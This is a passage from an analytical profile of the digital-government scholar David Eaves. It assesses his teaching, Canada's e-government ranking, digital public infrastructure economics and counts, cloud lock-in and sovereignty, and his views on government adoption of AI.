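The connection with Public Digital also led to *Covid-19*, an article Eaves wrote with Tom Loosemore, a partner at the firm, and two Kennedy School students. The article argued that government digital teams had been critical to the pandemic response. The teams had put emergency payments online and built self-assessment tools that took pressure off hospitals. A year later Eaves told Roy that governments which had invested in digital practices before the pandemic outperformed those that had not. This is plausible, but a government that set up a digital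 team early may have been better run in other ways, and Eaves and his co-authors had an interest in the teams' success.

### Ideas, delivery and Canada's ranking

Most of this teaching rests on Eaves's view that governments value devising policy more than carrying it out. Too many officials, he told the Canada School of Public Service, want to be "the person who whispers in the minister's ear". He thinks this neglect erodes trust because people judge a government by its small services. Someone who waits six to twelve months for a passport will not trust the same government to manage a pipeline.

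His example was Canada's fall from third to 47th place in the United Nations' e-government survey. He attributed the fall to Canada declaring victory too early and being more interested in policy than in operations. Service Canada, the federal agency that handles benefits and passports, had been innovative in the age of the toll-free telephone number, but the government never properly remade it for the web.

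The ranking supports this less well than it seems to, since Canada's overall score hardly changed. That score combines three components, of which only one measures online services. The other two cover telecommunications and "human capital", which is largely education. The United Nations figures for Canada are:

| Year | Rank | Overall score | Online services | Telecommunications | Human capital |
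|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.680 | 0.971 |
| 2016 | 14 | 0.828 | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.857 |
| 2020 | 28 | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.903 |
| 2022 | 32 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.926 |
| 2024 | 47 | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 0.872 |

The online services score is the most relevant to Eaves's argument, and it mostly moved in the opposite direction to Canada's ranking. It rose between 2010 and 2016 while Canada dropped eleven places. It then fell sharply, mostly between 2018 and 2020. It has recovered slightly since, but Canada has lost another 19 places. An article in OpenCanada, an international affairs magazine, attributes the decline mainly to online services, but only the human capital score fell between 2022 and 2024. Another OpenCanada article attributes part of the latest movement to changes in the survey's method.

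The size of Canada's fall also depends on the starting year. Canada ranked third in 2010, its peak, but between sixth and eighth in every edition from 2003 to 2008. Even measured from seventh place, the fall to 47th is large.

A second index supports Eaves's suspicion that other countries improved more than Canada declined. According to OpenCanada, Canada was among the top ten in the 2023 digital government index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the 2025 edition, Canada's score rose by 0.01 to 0.67, but other countries had overtaken it and the average was 0.70.

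None of this explains why they did. The reason could be that officials look down on operations, but OpenCanada blames the lack of shared systems for identity and data across Canada's federal, provincial and local governments. Eaves would need to show that the countries now ahead of Canada give more weight to carrying out policy. A ranking of countries is poor evidence for his argument, though he may well be right about how officials build their careers.

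### Does the teaching work?

Eaves and colleagues concede they have no evidence that their eight competences have changed how any government operates. They have surveyed the teachers who attended their workshops but have no direct access to those teachers' students.

A randomised trial in Brazil should provide better evidence. Eaves is running it with Christian Schuster of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Maria Alexandra Cunha of the Fundação Getúlio Vargas and Kim Mikkelsen of Roskilde University. According to the Blavatnik School, they plan to randomly assign 1,000 public managers and policy staff to either a digital leadership course or a waiting list. Random assignment should make the two groups similar at the start, so later differences can be attributed to the course. The researchers survey participants about their skills and attitudes before and after the training. They also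 use an innovation competition to test whether trained managers propose more and better ideas.

The course is a shortened version of DPI-662. According to Schuster and colleagues, it has 20 hours of classes over two weeks, eight hours of reading and three individual mentoring sessions, in which each participant develops an idea for a digital innovation. Eaves trained ten Brazilian experts to teach it. In his review of 2025, he reported that they had just finished teaching a first cohort of about 500 public servants, and that the team would compare this group with a second cohort due to take the course later. He believes this is the largest trial of its kind. Britain's Cabinet Office also commissioned a pilot trial of online digital training for civil servants, with Schuster among the advisers.

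The competition may overstate the course's effect. Participants prepare and present an idea with a mentor's help as part of their training, so they will already have an entry, while people on the waiting list will have to start from nothing. A higher number of entries from the trained group would therefore be weak evidence that the course works, and the quality of the entries would be more informative. Even a good entry is only a proposal, and Eaves complains that governments overrate proposals. To meet his standard, the researchers would have to find out how many of the ideas became working services. Judging the course that way will be harder once the waiting list has taken it too, because no untrained group will be left for comparison.

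The team does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

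## University College London: digital public infrastructure, cloud computing and AI

Eaves's Harvard post ended in 2022, and by April 2023 he was publishing from University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP). The institute teaches public servants and works with governments on policy. IIPP researchers believe that governments should help create and shape markets as well as repair them when they fail, according to the *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report* (Fetter, Rao and Eaves, 2025). Eaves has applied that idea to identity and payment systems and, more recently, to cloud computing.

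In mid-2026 Eaves was still an associate professor and co-deputy director there. He sat on the boards of Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age and the Coleridge Initiative, and had earlier served on the British government's digital expert advisory committee. He was also on the investment committee of Co-Develop, which a fellow speaker on a Chatham House panel described as a funder of digital public infrastructure (DPI) that had helped launch "50-in-5", a campaign for 50 countries to build such systems within five years. Eaves therefore has a role in funding DPI as well as measuring its growth.

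### Why identity, payments and data exchange

Eaves has two tests for infrastructure, a common standard and public influence over access. He justified them to the Canada School of Public Service mainly on grounds of cost. A business could set up its own electricity supply and perhaps gain a little efficiency, but using the shared one is cheaper. Once everybody uses it, the owner can charge far more than the service costs to run, which economists call extracting rent. Governments therefore strike bargains with owners. A private electricity company, for example, gets a more or less guaranteed profit in return for connecting remote communities. These bargains are meant to keep the price low, because most of the value lies in what people do with cheap power or water.

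Digital identity fits this pattern because a login becomes more useful as more services accept it, and whoever controls it can shut a person out of all of them. Eaves likes a line from Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's Aadhaar system: "There are no property rights until there's identity rights." Payments fit too. Eaves said he had been to a cash machine three times in five years, so private companies now stand between him and the state's money and can charge for doing so. A geopolitical dispute could also stop the payments. Data exchange fits because it works only when everybody uses common formats.

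Eaves thinks the most interesting work is happening in poorer countries, where many people have no bank account. In some places a teller walks through the neighbourhood with a phone around the neck. A customer who cannot read gives a thumbprint and asks the teller to pay a bill, and the phone stores the transaction until it next has a connection. He complains that officials in rich countries are reluctant to learn from such examples.

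Digital identity makes many people nervous, and Eaves says governments should listen to them. But he cannot imagine the century ending without some form of it, so he thinks the real choice is whether a government or a company such as Apple or Google runs it. Even if some digital identity is inevitable, that isn't the only choice, because a country can still decide how many services may require it and whether people may use something else.

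### What makes the infrastructure public

In *What is digital public infrastructure?*, Eaves and Sandman (2023) gave an early definition of DPI as society-wide digital capabilities that people need to take part in the digital era. They wanted such systems to be inclusive, interoperable (able to work with other suppliers' systems) and accountable to the public. A private company may own the system, since accountability can come through regulation.

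Other writers want more than that. Samdub (2025), in *"Digital Public Infrastructure" at a Turning Point*, reserves the acronym DPI for a specific model, influenced by India, that its supporters promoted worldwide between 2020 and 2024. Samdub uses "public digital infrastructures" for systems that combine public attributes, public functions and some form of public ownership. Krewer and Warso (2024), in *Digital Commons as Providers of Public Digital Infrastructure*, analyse the word "public" under the same three headings. The AI Now Institute's *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure* defines all three: anyone can use the system, it serves social and economic needs, and government or citizens share in producing, funding and controlling it.

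The AI Now Institute credits this analysis to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who founded IIPP, and cites *Digital public infrastructure and public value* (Eaves, Mazzucato and Vasconcellos, 2024). The paper argues that good values such as inclusion are necessary but not sufficient, and that the state also has to play a more active part in creating and governing the systems. Mazzucato and Eaves applied this to money in an April 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, urging policymakers to do more to shape or create digital payment systems.

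The two camps disagree about whether rules can substitute for ownership. Eaves's electricity example suggests they can, if a regulator is strong enough to enforce them. Where regulators are weak, ownership may be the only control a government has. But a government that owns the identity system can also misuse it, and weak regulators are unlikely to stop that either.

### The economics

Eaves works with Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, on how governments decide what to fund. Their 2025 paper with Beatriz Vasconcellos and Sumedha Deshmukh, *The economics of shared digital infrastructures*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to infrastructure. If a tax agency wants to build a login system, its business case will count the agency's own savings but probably leave out the savings for ten other agencies that could reuse the login later, and for companies that might build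 services on it. Each agency then buys its own system. *Digital Infrastructure* (Coyle, Eaves and Vasconcellos, 2026) compares this to building a dozen roads between the same two places, which no government would do.

The 2025 report proposes that officials assess direct effects, effects that develop over time, and changes in the market. It would also have finance ministries coordinate the spending, since they see every agency's budget. In slides for a fiscal forum in Tokyo, Eaves (2025) asked why these ministries had taken so little interest.

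Eaves says that the G20's digital economy working group adopted the method, and that the World Bank, the British Treasury and the Dominican Republic have discussed it with the team. He thinks it could "unlock billions in funding". The framework corrects a bias against shared systems but makes bad projects easier to defend, because supporters can always point to indirect benefits that have yet to appear. A finance ministry would want to see what happened in countries that have already built these systems. Fetter and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the qualities they measure are associated with better performance.

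### Counting the systems

The DPI Map is IIPP's attempt to find out how many of these systems exist. The team searches government websites, press releases and the publications of bodies such as the World Bank, and it now also accepts information from officials once it has checked it. The DPI Map's *Methodology* sets a short test for each kind of system, and the 2025 report gives the results for 210 countries:

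| System | What the team counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Digital identity | An active digital ID that lets people prove who they are online and that at least two sectors use | 64 |
| Payments | An active system that makes payments in real time and that the central bank runs, at least in part | 97 |
| Data exchange | An active system built to exchange data across sectors | 103 |

GovInsider's *Digital Public Infrastructure Map helps governments to understand the global state* reported 57, 93 and 103 from an earlier version of the map. The team has also revised its variables and corrected old records, so the increase does not necessarily mean that countries built new systems. It made its last round of corrections for 2025 in late October, according to the DPI Map's *Data* (2025), and the same totals appeared on screen in Eaves's January 2026 interview.

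Fetter and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to their criteria could significantly alter the results. A hundred countries claimed to have a digital ID in operation, and 90 of those systems could authenticate people online. The number fell to 64 when the team counted only systems used by two sectors.

A larger problem is that the tests for identity and data exchange omit Eaves's condition that the public must have influence over the terms of access. Only the payments test comes close, by requiring a role for the central bank. The team records privacy laws and oversight bodies, but it leaves them out of the headline count and cannot tell whether anyone enforces the rules. The figure of 64 is therefore best read as a count of countries with a digital identity system in real use, though some of those systems may not be public in Eaves's sense.

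Desk research also favours governments that publish a lot about themselves, which Fetter and colleagues give as one reason for Europe's strong results. It can produce odd entries too. Their list of leading data exchange systems includes South Africa's State Information Technology Agency, which is an organisation rather than a system. Still, nobody seems to have made a fuller count, and others are free to correct the data. Eaves says several development banks now use the map. Staff at Co-Develop, where Eaves holds a position, helped to review the 2025 report.

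### The commoditised stack

Eaves told GovInsider that countries build DPI to develop their economies, to regulate, or to protect their sovereignty. From 2025 he wrote mostly about sovereignty and the cloud, which is storage and computing power that customers rent in someone else's data centres. Three American providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, dominate this market. The industry calls them hyperscalers.

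*The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack* (Eaves, 2025) starts with lock-in. Amazon launched its S3 storage service in 2006. When Microsoft launched Azure two years later, it created its own incompatible storage, which Eaves calls the industry's "original sin". A customer who wants to change supplier has to reconfigure data, rewrite code and find staff who know the new system. Lock-in is worse with platform services, the ready-made components that programmers use to build applications. Eaves advised a government agency that had tried to stay independent by renting only storage and computing power from Amazon. For each new project, its staff could write a component themselves at great expense or use Amazon's version for far less, a financial logic Eaves found "irresistible".

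A domestic supplier can lock customers in as firmly as a foreign one. Eaves made this point in 2025 with Mike Bracken, his collaborator from the Harvard years, in a paper on Europe's digital strategy for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. They argued that a country that tries to own every layer of its technology will end up with isolated systems and less competition. Rather than "sovereignty", they favoured "agency", the practical ability to choose a supplier and to leave it. In a later report on Canada, where three American firms hold 85 per cent of the cloud market, Eaves and Curtis McCord warned of "maplewashed dependencies" on Canadian suppliers.

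Eaves proposes a commoditised stack, in which cloud services are so standardised that customers can switch suppliers as they switch electricity companies. He wants governments to use their purchasing power to bring this about, as they did with railways. In 1863 the United States required standard-gauge track on railways that received federal money. The industry followed, and in 1886 workers converted 14,000 miles of southern track in about 36 hours. Governments could likewise refuse to fund cloud suppliers that do not offer storage compatible with Amazon's S3. Microsoft could keep its own system if it also offered a compatible one.

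Eaves accepts that this would make one company's design the rule. Britain's Parliament chose Stephenson's gauge in 1846 because it was the most widely used, and Eaves thinks standards that are already widely adopted nearly always beat new ones drawn up by committee. His position is more pragmatic than Vancouver's 2009 motion, which asked for open standards from the start. It carries a risk that the railway gauge did not, because a gauge is a fixed distance, whereas Amazon can keep changing S3. Somebody would have to decide which version is the standard, and Eaves admits that governments have few models for managing shared software standards.

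Storage is also the easy part, and a rule on it would not have helped the agency he advised, which got into difficulty over platform services. His second proposal deals with those services. Governments would agree on open versions of common components, such as Britain's Pay and Notify services or India's Digit, that any supplier could host. He says South Africa used open platforms like these to build its MyMzansi app in weeks. This proposal looks more important than the storage rule and, unlike that rule, needs lasting cooperation between governments.

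Eaves's closest precedent is JEDI, a failed $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that allowed joint bids only from companies whose services worked together. Even a single winner would have set a standard within the military that rivals had to match. Eaves blames the failure on the companies' lawsuits and lobbying and on a change of president. He sees JEDI as a near miss, but it could equally be evidence against his plan. If the Pentagon could not make it work, a smaller government acting alone has little chance, so the plan probably requires many countries to buy together.

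### Who can read the data, and who can switch it off

The first argument for domestic control is legal. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. An order to stop serving a foreign customer could also apply to a data centre in that customer's own country. European law makes energy and telecommunications companies open their networks to competitors on fair terms, but Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) points out that there is no equivalent rule for the cloud.

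Interchangeable suppliers do not solve this if they are all American, because a government that can move its files freely between Amazon, Microsoft and Google is still within Washington's reach. It needs at least one good supplier outside American jurisdiction. That supplier needs customers while it is still small and expensive, and governments are the obvious candidates. On this view, building domestic capacity has to come before making suppliers interchangeable, or at least happen at the same time, because otherwise governments have no domestic supplier to switch to.

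Eaves concedes much of this. In *Cloud Is a Competitiveness Question* (2026), he wrote that he was not opposed to domestic capacity and that a national champion "may protect you from a kill switch". He disagrees about priorities, because a domestic supplier that is hard to leave still raises costs for every business that depends on it, and many countries cannot afford to build one.

In a talk at Chatham House later in 2026, Eaves tested the narrower policy of data localisation, or keeping data inside the country, against seven threats: foreign legal access, service cut-off, cyberattack, foreign firms extracting data, a lack of skills, high costs and natural disaster. Localisation does not prevent foreign legal access if an American company runs the local data centre. Holding one's own encryption keys helps, as does using a supplier that is truly outside American jurisdiction. Against hackers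 working for a hostile state, a large cloud provider's security team may well be better than the government's own. If the worry is that foreign firms will exploit citizens' data, who collects the data matters at least as much as where they store it.

Eaves writes that localisation "most clearly addresses" the threat of cut-off, though only if a domestic company runs the operation, and even then it will depend on imported hardware and software. He thinks this threat deserves far more attention than it gets. Being able to switch suppliers gives limited protection, because a government cannot move its files after somebody has blocked access to them. It would need an up-to-date copy with another supplier beforehand, and that supplier would have to be beyond the reach of whoever ordered the cut-off. Common standards would make such a copy cheaper to keep, which is a good argument for the commoditised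 stack.

Eaves also gives examples of physical danger to data. At the 2022 meeting in Bellagio, most of the digital leaders favoured localisation. The exception was a Ukrainian, who showed them photographs of bombed data centres. Because of such dangers, Estonia keeps copies of core government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took down 647 services and, by Eaves's figures, destroyed 96 systems and about 858 terabytes of working documents that had no backup.

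Eaves draws a stronger conclusion from the Korean fire than it supports. The government lost the files because it kept them in one place, and a second site elsewhere in South Korea could have saved them. Ukraine and Estonia are better evidence, since an invasion can threaten every site in a country at once.

Eaves recommends using several kinds of storage and separating the government's own data from the rest of the economy's. That distinction settles much of the dispute. For population registers, tax records and payment systems, a copy under domestic control is probably worth the extra cost, with another copy abroad if war or disaster is a serious risk. Requiring every shop and start-up to store its data in the country would be much harder to justify.

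Eaves put his case to Europe's finance ministers in Luxembourg on 11 June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Eurogroup, 11 June 2026* records that he introduced their discussion of technological sovereignty, in a format that also includes ministers from outside the euro area. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the group's president, had invited him; the two knew each other from Pierrakakis's time as Greece's digital minister. Eaves said the ministers were curious and engaged. The record lists no decision, and the published comments by Pierrakakis and the European commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis do not amount to support for standardising the cloud. Pierrakakis said that Europe has "a scale deficit" and fails to nurture global champions. Dombrovskis said in his *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the Eurogroup press conference* that sovereignty and competitiveness "go hand-in-hand".

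### Artificial intelligence

Eaves's fullest statement on AI in government comes from the Canada School of Public Service interview, published on 28 January 2026. He expected the long-term effects to be "very real and very significant" and the short-term ones to be much less clear, especially for government. He did not want governments to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars finding out where AI is useful. He thought companies should take that risk, and governments should adopt a practice within a few years of it being proven, rather than the decades they can take now. His reason was that betraying the public's trust is "existential" for a government, whereas a company that does so can go bust and be replaced by others.

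He was more worried about truth, because AI makes it easy to produce convincing fakes and governments keep the authoritative record of who is a citizen, who owns which land and what the law says. Although he has long been sceptical of blockchain, he was surprised that newspapers do not register every photograph and video in a ledger that readers could check. He thought governments would have to work much harder to prove that their records are genuine.

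According to his biography, Eaves writes about AI governance for several publications, including Lawfare and *The Economist*. He appeared on Lawfare's podcast in 2025. His blog posts on the cloud from June 2026 onwards do not discuss how governments should use AI.

His history of the cloud gives a reason to doubt the advice that governments should follow companies in adopting AI. By the time cloud computing was proven, the hyperscalers had already built incompatible services, and governments that adopted them became locked in too. The same could happen with AI if governments wait for companies to settle on suppliers and then copy their choices. Governments could still let companies use AI first, but they would need to insist early that customers be able to change suppliers.
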